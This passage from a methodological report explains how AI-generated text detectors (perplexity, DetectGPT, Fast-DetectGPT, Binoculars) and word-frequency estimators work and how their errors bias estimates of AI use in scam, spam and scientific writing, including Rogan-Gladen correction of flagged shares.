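**Token rank.** A token can have a low probability simply because many other tokens would fit equally well. After "My name is", even the most likely name may have a probability of 0.01. GLTR therefore uses a token's rank in the model's list of predictions, and colours each word by whether it was in the top 10, the top 100, the top 1,000 or further down. Gehrmann and colleagues tested rank and average probability on 50 articles from each of three machine sources and three human ones. Rank had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average probability. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

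**Probability curvature.** Averages of probability or rank depend heavily on the subject of the text. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with slightly altered versions of itself instead. Another model replaces about 15% of the words, two at a time, and repeats this to make around 100 rewrites. The score is

$$d = \log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{rewrites})$$

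divided by the spread of the rewrites' log probabilities. If an LLM wrote the text, it has usually already picked likely wording, so most changes make the text less probable. A generated passage might have a log probability of −200 and rewrites that average −215, while a human passage has −260 and its rewrites −259. On news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, an open model, the AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier score.

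**Faster curvature.** DetectGPT is slow because it scores 100 rewrites of every text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead compares each token with others that a model could have put in the same place. Its score is $(\log p(x) - \tilde\mu)/\tilde\sigma$, where $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability when a model picks the tokens. The score is typically around 3 for machine text and around 0 for human text. A test that took DetectGPT 22 hours took Fast-DetectGPT four minutes.

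**Binoculars.** An analyst who sees only the finished text doesn't know the prompt, and an odd prompt makes the text look surprising. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the "capybara problem", after a request to GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The result had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. Binoculars divides the surprise of the text by the surprise that one would expect if a model were choosing the words:

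$$B = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}}{\log \text{X-PPL}}$$

The denominator of the Binoculars score is the log of the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a closely related model. The capybara text scored 0.73, so its denominator was about 3.0. Human text averages around 1, and Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as machine text. Hans and colleagues report that it detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays with a false positive rate of 0.01%. Asking a model to write like a pirate lowered the sensitivity by only one percentage point.

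Bao and colleagues compared several of these scores on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They could not see these models' probabilities, so they scored the texts with a much smaller open model, GPT-Neo. Each column below averages over three collections of text, which differ slightly between the open models and the OpenAI ones.

| AUROC | Five open models, each scoring its own text | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
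| Average log probability | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Entropy (the model's average uncertainty) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

DetectGPT was much better than plain probability when each model scored its own text, but worse on ChatGPT and GPT-4. Entropy did even worse. Its AUROC of 0.27 on ChatGPT means that it ranked machine text and human text in the wrong order about three quarters of the time, so researchers had assumed the wrong direction for ChatGPT. Similarly, Gehrmann and colleagues found in 2019 that their entropy results contradicted those of a 2008 study, and they attributed the change to better language models. A study that uses entropy as a feature needs to establish which direction points to AI for the LLMs that spammers use.

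#### Results on newer models

These methods are now mainly of historical interest or used as baselines for newer detectors. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) tested them on text from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash models. When Gemini generated the text, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 and DetectGPT had 0.63 to 0.67. When Gemini only polished or rewrote a text, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.66, not far from guessing. This matters for fraud because attackers may use LLMs mainly to fix their grammar.

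*Mixture of Detectors* (2025) found that Binoculars flagged about 68% of AI texts and 10% of human ones, far worse than the 90% and 0.01% in the other test. Neither test covers models released in 2026.

### Predictable text that people wrote

Schnell makes the general point that low perplexity can be a real statistical signal and still have more than one possible cause. Writing in a second language can lower perplexity, and so can the conventions of a technical field. In abusive text, the main causes are probably templates, boilerplate and copying.

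Templates are predictable because they consist of phrases that many people have used before. In "Dear valued customer, your account has been suspended", most words after the first two are easy to predict, whoever typed them. Gehrmann and colleagues expected their method to detect such text. They listed rule-based templates among the ways of generating text that favour likely words, and one of their three machine sources was Heliograf, which the *Washington Post* used to write up local sports results. If a spammer in 2015 had filled in a template with a short program, a detector that flagged the email as machine-made would have been partly right, although no LLM was involved.

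Boilerplate is predictable whoever writes it, and Binoculars only partly corrects for this by dividing the actual surprise by the expected surprise. In the simplest case, one model computes both quantities. If that model gives a probability of 0.9 to the word that follows and 0.1 to a single alternative, the expected surprise is about 0.33 and the actual surprise is 0.11, for a ratio of 0.32. Whenever a text uses the model's most likely word, the actual surprise can't exceed the expected surprise. A human template made mostly of obvious words will therefore tend to score below 1, though the occasional unusual word raises the score. Fast-DetectGPT has the same property because it compares the same two quantities, by subtracting instead of dividing.

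Text that the scoring model has memorised is the extreme case. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on the US Constitution, which appears many times in LLM training data. The Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the machine range, and three of the 11 famous texts they tried fell on the machine side of the threshold. They argue that this is consistent with what the score measures, since an LLM could easily have produced a memorised text, and that flagging such text may be desirable in plagiarism checks. In a study of AI use in fraud, however, flagging a memorised human text is an error. Well-known scam letters have circulated for years, and researchers have posted collections of them online, where LLM developers may have gathered them as training data, so a famous "Nigerian prince" letter could look machine-made for the same reason.

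Quoted material can outweigh the sender's own writing in a perplexity score. Suppose a fraudulent email has 40 tokens of new text with a log-perplexity of 3.0 and a copied legal disclaimer of 160 tokens with a log-perplexity of 1.0. The average is 1.4, which gives a perplexity of 4.1 for the whole email, compared with 20 for the new text alone. Propaganda posts that paste in a news report or an official statement have the same problem. Removing signatures, disclaimers and quoted text before scoring would help, but a program must first identify them.

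Other features can make LLM-written text look more human. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars gave random sequences of tokens a confidently human score of about 1.35, because an LLM would almost never write them. A tracking code or a string of random characters at the bottom of an LLM-written email would therefore make the email look more human. Unusual content also raises plain perplexity, because the score can't separate surprising content from surprising wording (*Decoupling Content and Expression*, 2025). An LLM-written appeal from an astronaut stranded in orbit could thus have a higher perplexity than a human-written parcel notice.

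As with complexity scores, a change in the mix of abuse can look like a change in AI use, for instance when parcel scams with fixed wording replace long personal stories. An analyst can measure this effect by scoring old spam of each type separately. If parcel scams from 2019 already have low perplexity, the same score in 2025 is poor evidence of AI.

### Short messages

Perplexity scores are noisy for short texts because they average the surprise of individual tokens, which varies a lot. If 11 tokens in a 12-token message each have a probability of 0.5 and one, an unusual surname, has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity is 4.1, compared with 2 without the surname. In a 300-token message, the same surname would raise the perplexity only from 2 to 2.06.

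The noise also changes a detector's error rates. Suppose the surprise of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2.5, human text has an average surprise 0.4 higher than LLM text, and a detector flags texts whose average surprise is below a threshold set to give a 5% false positive rate at 500 tokens. If the tokens vary independently, the same threshold gives roughly the following results.

| Length | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged |
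|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 97% | 5% |
| 20 tokens | 65% | 37% |

If a gang switches from long emails to text messages, the share of its messages flagged as AI-written could rise from 5% to 37% even if humans wrote all of them. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is general. A study of short messages therefore needs a false positive rate measured on short messages.

In most published tests, detectors were more accurate on longer passages. Bao and colleagues cut stories to different lengths and found that Fast-DetectGPT grew steadily more accurate with length. DetectGPT's accuracy on stories by GPT-4, however, rose at first and then fell once passages were longer than 90 words. Mitchell and colleagues also saw some decline on long passages and suspected that the model making the rewrites lost track when it had too many gaps to fill at once.

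Schnell cautions on theoretical grounds that a longer text can't make the best possible detector worse, but doesn't guarantee that the detector's errors shrink to zero. The noise from individual tokens averages out over a long email, while the effect of a template remains.

According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), most detectors have a recommended minimum text length because they are unreliable below it, and Turnitin, which sells detection to universities, suggests 300 words. Applying a minimum makes the scores more reliable but excludes short messages. Many phishing emails and nearly all text messages have fewer than 300 words, so an estimate from the remaining messages applies only to long ones. If senders who use LLMs write longer messages than other senders, the estimate will also overstate the AI share of all abuse.

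### The scoring model and the language

Perplexity depends on the model used to compute it, so a score of 15 under one model can't be compared with a 15 under another. Detection works best when the scoring model also wrote the text, but spam analysts rarely know which LLM did. Mitchell and colleagues tested three open models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, in all nine combinations of writer and scorer. Accuracy fell when the writer and scorer differed, and GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better than GPT-J at scoring other models' text, though GPT-J is larger.

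In *Mixture of Detectors*, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 97.5% of the AI texts when it used the model Falcon-7B and 84% when it used GPT-Neo. It flagged 8% of the human texts with either model. At these rates, if a security company switched from GPT-Neo to Falcon-7B between two annual reports, and LLMs wrote 30% of the messages in both years, the flagged share would rise from 31% to 35%.

Fast-DetectGPT's original paper used GPT-J and GPT-Neo, but its developers' code page now proposes a pair of newer Llama models, according to *SPADE* (2026). *SPADE* runs both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with three different pairs of models. Commercial products can change even more. *DAMASHA* describes GPTZero in terms of perplexity and burstiness, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural classifier trained on large collections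 of human and LLM text. Anyone who compares GPTZero scores from different years has to check whether the product still worked the same way.

The term "zero-shot", which researchers use for these detectors, can also mislead, because it suggests that they need no training data. Fraser and colleagues point out that a user still has to pick a threshold, and recommend choosing it with data from the same domain and the same LLMs. However, Mitchell and colleagues found that a single DetectGPT threshold of about 0.1 worked reasonably well for four kinds of text, though the texts were mostly edited prose and did not include fraud.

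Detection accuracy depends on language because scoring models predict some languages better than others. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on ChatGPT text in Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic. It rarely flagged human text but missed much of the machine text in all four languages, probably because the Falcon models it used were weak in them. The team expected a stronger multilingual pair of models to do better, and *VietBinoculars* (2025) has since adapted the method to Vietnamese. In multilingual spam, the flagged share could drop when a campaign switches from English to Russian, even if the same LLM writes the messages. An analyst should therefore estimate the AI-written share separately for each language, with separate controls.

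### Tests on emails and posts

Most of the figures so far come from tests on news articles, encyclopaedia entries, stories and essays. Tests on abusive messages are harder to design. In *David versus Goliath*, Greco, Desolda and colleagues combined 1,000 human phishing emails from two public collections with 1,000 emails from WormGPT, a chatbot adapted to comply with malicious requests. They trained several kinds of classifier on 30 features computed from each email. A neural network was 99.78% accurate, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, was 99.03% accurate.

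The high accuracy may again reflect the collections more than AI use in general, because Greco and colleagues used one basic prompt for all the LLM emails, varying only the topic and persuasion technique. The prompt asked for "very detailed" emails with American names for sender and recipient and an invented link. The collections could also distort a perplexity score, because the scoring model may have seen the human emails in training, which would make them look more machine-like.

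Social media posts are especially hard to classify because they are so short. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested tweets with a trained classifier and several predictability scores, including average log probability, token rank, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. It calibrated each score's threshold on tweets of the same kind. Under these conditions, tweets that standard LLMs wrote from a topic alone were completely detectable. Detection can therefore work on short texts, at least when an analyst has plenty of matching examples with known authors, but researchers rarely have such examples from a real propaganda campaign.

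Antonakaki and Ioannidis studied 353,223 messages about wars and diplomacy from Telegram and Reddit, looking for coordination between channels rather than judging individual posts. The signs they used included repeated phrases, similar meanings and the timing of posts. They note that political posts may be translated, summarised, edited by people or mixed with genuine quotations and links, all of which makes detectors less reliable. Their method avoids the weaknesses of perplexity, but it detects coordination rather than LLM use, since people can coordinate without an LLM and someone who uses one may be working alone.

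## Marker words and estimates from word frequencies

Counting words across a whole collection avoids much of the noise that makes perplexity unreliable for short texts. One email containing "delve" is weak evidence of AI involvement, since people use the word too. But if the share of emails containing it suddenly grows tenfold, an analyst can try to estimate from the rise how many emails LLMs wrote or edited. Researchers developed the two main methods for this on scientific writing, and neither labels individual texts.

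### Finding the markers

One way to find marker words is to compare recent texts with older ones. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed contained each word in each year from 2010 to 2024. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected from its earlier trend, and "underscores" in about 14 times as many. Some common words had smaller relative increases but appeared in more additional abstracts. The share containing "potential", for example, was 5.2 percentage points above its trend.

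Vocabulary had also shifted sharply during the Covid pandemic, but almost entirely in words about the subject, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, most of the words that stood out were style words, which can appear in a paper on any topic. Kobak and colleagues found 379 of these, two thirds of them verbs. They sorted the words into content and style without seeing the year each one stood out.

Another way to find marker words is to have an LLM write the same kind of document as people do and compare the two. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 review papers that human experts had already reviewed for a machine learning conference, using the conference's review questions. Adjectives typical of GPT-4's reviews included "commendable", "meticulous" and "intricate". In reviews submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024, "meticulous" was about 35 times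 as likely to occur in a sentence as before. *Delving Into PubMed Records* reports that other early lists, which added "realm", also came from comparisons with texts of known origin.

Comparing new texts with older ones picks up any change in word use, including changes caused by the news. "Ebola" was ten times as frequent as expected in 2015. Comparing texts with LLM output shows only what one model writes in response to one prompt. A marker is more convincing if both comparisons identify it, as with the phrase "rather than". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in language-technology papers from 2019 and 0.99 in papers from 2026. They then had GPT models write papers from only the titles and abstracts of 400 of these papers, and the generated papers used the phrase even more often. The habit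 may come from training models on choices that people or other models make between pairs of answers. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that these choices favour answers with the phrase.

Punctuation and sentence structure have changed too. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) studied 638,937 abstracts of preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and tested whether the monthly trend in each feature changed when ChatGPT appeared. Em dashes and lists of exactly three items became more common relative to their earlier trends, and sentences became less deeply nested. Use of "across" kept rising, but use of "delve" rose and then fell. Flesch-Kincaid grades rose by an extra 0.17 to 0.55 grades a year, mostly because words got longer.

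Marker lists don't transfer between languages. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) found that the verb *sisahada* ("suggest") appeared in 21.4% of Korean abstracts in 2026, compared with an expected 5.3%. Plain verbs became less common, and *araboda* ("look into") fell to about a quarter of its expected frequency. The Korean shift began in late 2024, a year after the English one.

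### The arithmetic for one word

Let $h$ be the share of human-written texts that contain a marker word, $a$ the share of AI-involved texts that contain it, and $f$ the share observed in the collection. If a share $\alpha$ of the collection has AI involvement, the formula for average complexity scores works here too, with these shares in place of the averages:

$$\alpha = \frac{f-h}{a-h}.$$

Suppose a marker word occurs in 2% of human texts and 12% of AI texts, and an analyst finds it in 5% of the collection. The estimated share of AI texts in the collection is (5 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 30%.

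With 10,000 independent texts, chance can easily move the observed 5% by 0.4 points in either direction. Dividing this by the 10-point difference between AI and human texts gives an error of about 4 points in the estimate. With a million texts, the error shrinks to about 0.4 points.

If people have started to use the word more themselves, so that $h$ is really 3%, the correct estimate is (5 − 3)/(12 − 3), or 22%. An analyst who still uses the old 2% will report 30% however many texts the collection contains, and a million texts will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong figure. The AI reference matters just as much. If $h$ is 2% but the senders' prompts produce the word in only 8% of their texts instead of 12%, the 5% observed implies an AI share of 50%.

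### Excess vocabulary

Nobody has a representative sample of the LLM text that scientists have put into their papers, so $a$ is hard to know. Kobak and colleagues avoid needing it. They project each word's human frequency forward from the last two years before LLMs could have had much effect:

$$\hat h_{2024} = f_{2022} + 2\,\max(f_{2022}-f_{2021},\,0), \qquad \delta = f_{2024}-\hat h_{2024}.$$

If a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022, the projection for 2024 is 1.6%. If the observed frequency is 4.6%, the gap $\delta$ is 3 percentage points. If a word was becoming rarer, the formula keeps the projection at the 2022 level, which makes the gap smaller and the estimate more cautious.

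If the projection is right, LLMs must have processed at least 3% of the abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because the gap leaves out LLM-processed abstracts that lack the word and those whose authors would have used it anyway. The lower bound from a single word can be far below the true share, as in the example where the AI share is 30% but the gap is also just 3 points.

Kobak and colleagues tightened the estimate by counting the abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer style words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4. They concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. An earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024), found about 11% with data up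 to June 2024.

The agreement between the two word sets gives the projection some support but doesn't prove it right. If scientists have picked up "crucial" and "notably" from reading LLM text, estimates from both sets will be too high. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such borrowing from direct LLM use, though they expect borrowing to be much smaller and slower.

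Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, derived a better bound from the same counts. Since $a$ can't exceed 100%,

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{f-h}{1-h} \;\ge\; f-h.$$

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with a projected 33%. The gap is 17 points. Dividing it by 0.67 gives a better bound of 25%, because this corrects for the third of abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway.

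They then used sets of marker words so large that almost every LLM-assisted paper should contain at least one, and treated the bound as an estimate. For one set, 17% of papers contained none of the words in 2022, and 5% contained none in 2025. If that 5% is all human-written, and 17% of human-written papers still lack the words, then human-written papers make up about 5/17 of the total, or 29%, and about 71% involve AI. The published estimate for this set is 68% because it uses a projection for 2025 instead of the 2022 figure.

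Estimates of this kind can be very sensitive to the projection. Among papers from the United States, the share without a marker fell from 7% to 3%, which by the same arithmetic would imply an AI share of 57%. The published estimate is 39%, presumably because the share without a marker was already falling before ChatGPT. Projecting 5% instead of 7% for 2025 lowers the result to 40%.

### The mixture estimator

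Liang and colleagues use many words at once and do need an AI reference, which they get from their LLM-written reviews. They call the approach distributional GPT quantification. Let $h_t$ be the share of human sentences that contain the adjective $t$, and $a_t$ the share of AI sentences that contain it. The probability of a human sentence $x$ is then approximately

$$P_H(x) = \prod_{t\in x} h_t \;\prod_{t\notin x} (1-h_t),$$

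and $P_A(x)$ is the same formula with $a_t$ in place of $h_t$. The first product covers the adjectives in the sentence and the second covers all the adjectives that are missing from it. The formula treats adjectives as if they occurred independently of each other, which isn't true but keeps the calculation simple.

If a share $\alpha$ of the sentences comes from an LLM, the log-likelihood of a collection of $n$ sentences is

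$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big[(1-\alpha)\,P_H(x_i) + \alpha\,P_A(x_i)\big].$$

The estimate is the value of $\alpha$ that maximizes $\mathcal{L}$, which is the mixture that makes the observed sentences most probable. A sentence that is more probable in AI text than in human text raises the estimate, and one that is equally probable in both has no effect. If the vocabulary has only one word, the estimate reduces to the formula $(f-h)/(a-h)$.

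Liang and colleagues also proved that the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the collection grows. The proof holds only if the analyst knows both word distributions exactly, so it covers sampling error but not reference error.

### Tests with known answers

To test the mixture estimator, Liang and colleagues mixed reviews from before ChatGPT with LLM-written ones, varying the LLM-written share from 0% to 25%. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth, even for conferences whose reviews they had not used as a reference. The best classifier they tried was off by as much as 11.2 points on those conferences. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, three other detectors, including DetectGPT, gave almost the same estimate whatever the true share was.

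When the collection contained no AI text, the estimator still put the share of AI text at 1.0% to 2.4%, so small estimates are hard to tell from zero.

The main test was also a favourable one, because the same LLM wrote both the reference texts and the test texts. When Liang and colleagues changed the prompt for the test texts, the largest error rose to 3.9 points. When the reference came from GPT-3.5 and the test texts from GPT-4, the estimator overstated the AI share by up to 5.4 points. The choice of reference model made a large difference to the estimates for real reviews:

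| Conference reviews | GPT-4 reference | GPT-3.5 reference |
|---|---|---|
| CoRL 2023 | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| ICLR 2024 | 10.6% | 16.3% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 16.9% | 24.0% |

The estimates made with either reference support the conclusion that reviewers at these conferences had begun to use LLMs, since estimates for earlier years were below 4%. The exact share is much less certain. For Nature family journals, the estimate with a GPT-4 reference rose only slightly, from 1.0% to 1.6%.

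These percentages estimate the share of sentences that LLMs wrote or substantially changed. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT only correct the grammar of human reviews, the estimate hardly rose. When they had an LLM expand a reviewer's outline into a full review, the estimator counted nearly all of the result as AI text. The estimator therefore measures something narrower than AI involvement in the broad sense, which includes proofreading.

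Holzwarth and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated documents and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulated human word frequencies did not change over time, so the test checked the arithmetic but not the projection, which is the riskiest part of the method.

Lee ran a more demanding check, a placebo test that applies the method to years before ChatGPT, when the correct estimate is zero. The estimated excess was between 0.1 and 2.2 points for single words and at most 2.9 points for sets of words. Lee chose the words in each set using half of the journals and measured the excess in the other half, so that chance increases in the first half would not inflate the result. The test also revealed a serious error in which some words seemed 30 times as frequent as expected in one pre-ChatGPT year, because the mix of journals and the section headings in the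 abstracts had changed.

### How far the estimates diverge

Scientific writing is probably the best case for these methods, since researchers have millions of dated texts from before ChatGPT. Even so, published estimates for 2024 range from 4%, for the introductions of papers in Nature-family journals, to 52%, for full biomedical papers. Holzwarth and colleagues collected many of them and added their own. The table shows a selection:

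| Texts | Method | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full papers in the Dimensions database | Frequency gap | at least 12% |
| PubMed abstracts | Frequency gap | at least 14% |
| Computer science abstracts, February | Mixture | 18% |
| Abstracts in PubMed Central | Large marker sets | 31% |
| Computer science abstracts, January | Mixture | 35% |
| Full papers from four publishers | Overlap of marker-word rates | 36% |
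| Full papers in PubMed Central | Large marker sets | 52% |

The two mixture estimates are the most informative to compare because they cover the same kind of abstracts from the arXiv preprint server, only a month apart, yet one is about twice the other. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute this to the different prompts and models that the two research teams used for their AI references. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each method counts. A frequency gap is only a lower bound, so 14% and 31% could both be correct.

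The length of the text matters as well. A full paper counts as LLM-assisted if any part of it shows the markers, and a longer text has more room for them. To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues also cut random 255-word pieces from each one:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Whole abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
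| 255 words of Discussion | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| 255 words of Methods | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |
| 255 words from anywhere in the paper | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

At the end of 2025, the estimated AI share for the same papers was 89% when counted by paper and 40% when counted by 255-word piece. Every row shows a steep rise, so the direction of the trend is much better established than its level. In a mid-2025 survey, more than 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for writing assistance. Holzwarth and colleagues see this as support for their estimates, but surveys count people rather than papers, and researchers who use LLMs may be more or less willing to answer than those who don't.

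In Lee's Korean data, estimates for the same texts varied widely by method. For abstracts from 2026, the best single word gave a lower bound of 16.1%, a set of words gave 33.0%, and the estimator of Holzwarth and colleagues gave 72.1%. When Lee kept only words that three LLM annotators all classified as style, the 33.0% figure fell to 14.7%, so changes in subject matter could account for a good part of the higher figure.

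Lee also generated 1,437 Korean abstracts with five LLMs as an AI reference. Assuming researchers used the models the way Lee's drafting prompts did, the estimated AI share in 2026 is between 77% and 97%, and the full range of uncertainty extends above 100%. A share above 100% is impossible, so an estimate that high is a sign that the reference doesn't fit the data. Prompts that asked only for light polishing could not have produced the observed vocabulary even if every author had used them.

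### Complaints, press releases and job postings

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) extends the mixture method beyond science. The estimated share of LLM-assisted text, which the *Computational Approaches* dissertation also reports, is about 18% for consumer complaints, up to 24% for corporate press releases, nearly 14% for United Nations press releases, and just below 10% for job postings by small firms. In tests on mixtures of known composition, the error for corporate press releases was below 3.3 percentage points.

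Before ChatGPT was released, the estimates for press releases stayed around 2% to 3%, which the paper treats as false positives. They began to rise about two quarters after the release and levelled off at around 15% on two of the three platforms. Adoption may have slowed, but the estimates could also level off if newer models or more careful users produced fewer of the words in the original AI reference.

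Consumer complaints are the closest of these to abusive text, since many different people write them, without a shared house style, to get something from the reader. The 18% estimate makes it plausible that people use LLMs for everyday persuasive writing, including fraud. But the figure does not apply directly to fraud, because people with a genuine complaint have different reasons to use an LLM and little reason to hide it.

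### What abusive text would need

To use either method on spam or propaganda, an analyst needs human texts that match the ones under study in language, type and length. Scientific vocabulary is unusually stable. Kobak and colleagues found that from 2013 to 2019, no word's frequency rose more than one percentage point above its projection. Fraudsters change their stories whenever a new one works, so a projection of scam vocabulary from 2021 and 2022 may fail badly by 2025. Style words should be less affected than words like "parcel" or "refund", but a romance scam and a fake invoice probably differ in style too.

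Repeated templates also distort these estimates. Suppose one human-written campaign accounts for 500 of 10,000 emails and its template contains the word "crucial". The share of emails with the word rises by almost 5 points, and an analyst using excess vocabulary would conclude that AI was involved in at least that share of the emails. Grouping near-identical messages and counting each group once would prevent this. Signatures and disclaimers distort word counts as well as perplexity. Kobak and colleagues used more than 100 search patterns to remove publishers' notices from the abstracts, which are far tidier than email.

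The mixture method also needs AI texts made with the prompts that abusers use. For peer reviews, the conferences' own instructions were a sensible guess at what reviewers would paste into a chatbot. Fraud has no equivalent. Some senders accidentally leave an LLM's instructions in the published text, but careful ones don't. Analysts could build several references, using different models and tasks such as writing a message from scratch, translating it or rewriting an old template, and publish the range of estimates, which might be wide, as it was for the Korean abstracts. If attackers mainly use LLMs to fix typos and grammar, as the lead author on the study of one company's spam suggested, the mixture method would miss most of that use.

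The excess-vocabulary method doesn't require guessing which prompts people used, so it is the more natural starting point for abusive text. Its results would be credible only if it also found almost no excess in several years of abusive messages from before ChatGPT. If a spam archive shows gaps of 10 points in those earlier years, a 10-point gap in 2025 is no evidence of LLM use.

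## From flagged texts to a share of the population

Word-frequency methods estimate how many texts involve AI without classifying individual texts. Many published figures come from the simpler procedure of running a detector over a collection and reporting the percentage it flags. That percentage includes human texts flagged by mistake and leaves out AI-involved texts the detector missed, and these two errors rarely cancel out.

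Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with medical tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and derived a correction.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let $p$ be the share of texts with AI involvement, $s$ the detector's sensitivity, $f$ its false positive rate and $q$ the share of texts it flags. The flagged texts are the AI-involved ones it catches plus the human ones it gets wrong:

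$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Subtracting $f$ from both sides gives $q - f = p\,(s-f)$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

This is the same formula as for average complexity scores and single marker words, with the detector's flag as the feature.

Suppose a detector flags 30% of a collection and has a sensitivity of 72%. If its false positive rate is 1%, the AI share is (0.30 − 0.01)/(0.72 − 0.01), or 41%. If its false positive rate is 28.5%, the AI share is (0.30 − 0.285)/(0.72 − 0.285), or 3%. The share of flags that are correct is the sensitivity times the AI share, divided by the share flagged ($sp/q$), a standard result also given in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. It is 98% in the first case and 8% in the second.

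The flagged share can therefore be too low or too high. With a sensitivity of 72% and a false positive rate of 1%, it equals the true AI share only when that share is 3.4%. It is too high for smaller shares and too low for larger ones, so a real rise from 1% to 40% would appear as a rise from 1.7% to 29%.

The correction works poorly when $s$ and $f$ are close together, because dividing by a small difference magnifies every error. If they are equal, the detector flags the same share of texts whatever the truth is, and the formula breaks down. The result can also be impossible. If the detector flags 30% of texts but has a sensitivity of only 25% and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives an AI share of 121%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that no true share could have produced this combination, so at least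 one of the error rates must be wrong for the collection. (Chance can also push an estimate slightly out of range in a small sample.)

Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when estimating how often two reviewers' comments on a paper are similar. This makes sense for a single estimate, since a share can't be negative. But an analyst who does it for many collections with no AI text and averages the results will get a share above zero, because the negative errors are removed and the positive ones remain. Replacing a strongly negative estimate also hides a useful warning that the assumed false positive rate is wrong.

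#### How uncertain the corrected share is

Analysts usually have to estimate $s$ and $f$ from test texts, which adds uncertainty. If they score $n$ texts, measure sensitivity on $m$ AI-involved texts and measure the false positive rate on $r$ human texts, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{r}\right].$$

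Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to an HIV survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive, or 5.3%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from the false positive rate, because the study that measured it included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

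The same can happen with spam. If a detector flags 30% of 10,000 independent messages, and has a measured sensitivity of 72% on 200 AI-written texts and a false positive rate of 4.5% on 200 human-written texts, the estimated AI share is 38% with a standard error of 2.3 points. Scoring a million messages instead would only reduce the standard error to 2.2 points, whereas testing the detector on 2,000 texts of each kind would reduce it to about 1 point.

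### Negative controls

The false positive rate is easier to measure than the false negative rate, because analysts can use old texts as negative controls without labeling them. Controls are most useful when they come from the same source as the texts under study. For example, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measures false positives on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release.

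The admissions study also found that the false positive rate depends on what counts as AI use. GPTZero and Pangram, another commercial detector, rarely labeled the old essays "AI", but their false positive rates rose when their "mixed" label also counted as AI use. For GPTZero, counting mixed labels and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. Counting the labels that would capture AI polishing in fraud therefore also increases false positives.

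People used grammar checkers such as Grammarly well before 2022, so older texts can also show software influence. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) argue in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* that such tools usually made small local edits, and therefore treat flags on papers from 2020 to 2022 as errors of the method.

### The study of five million web pages

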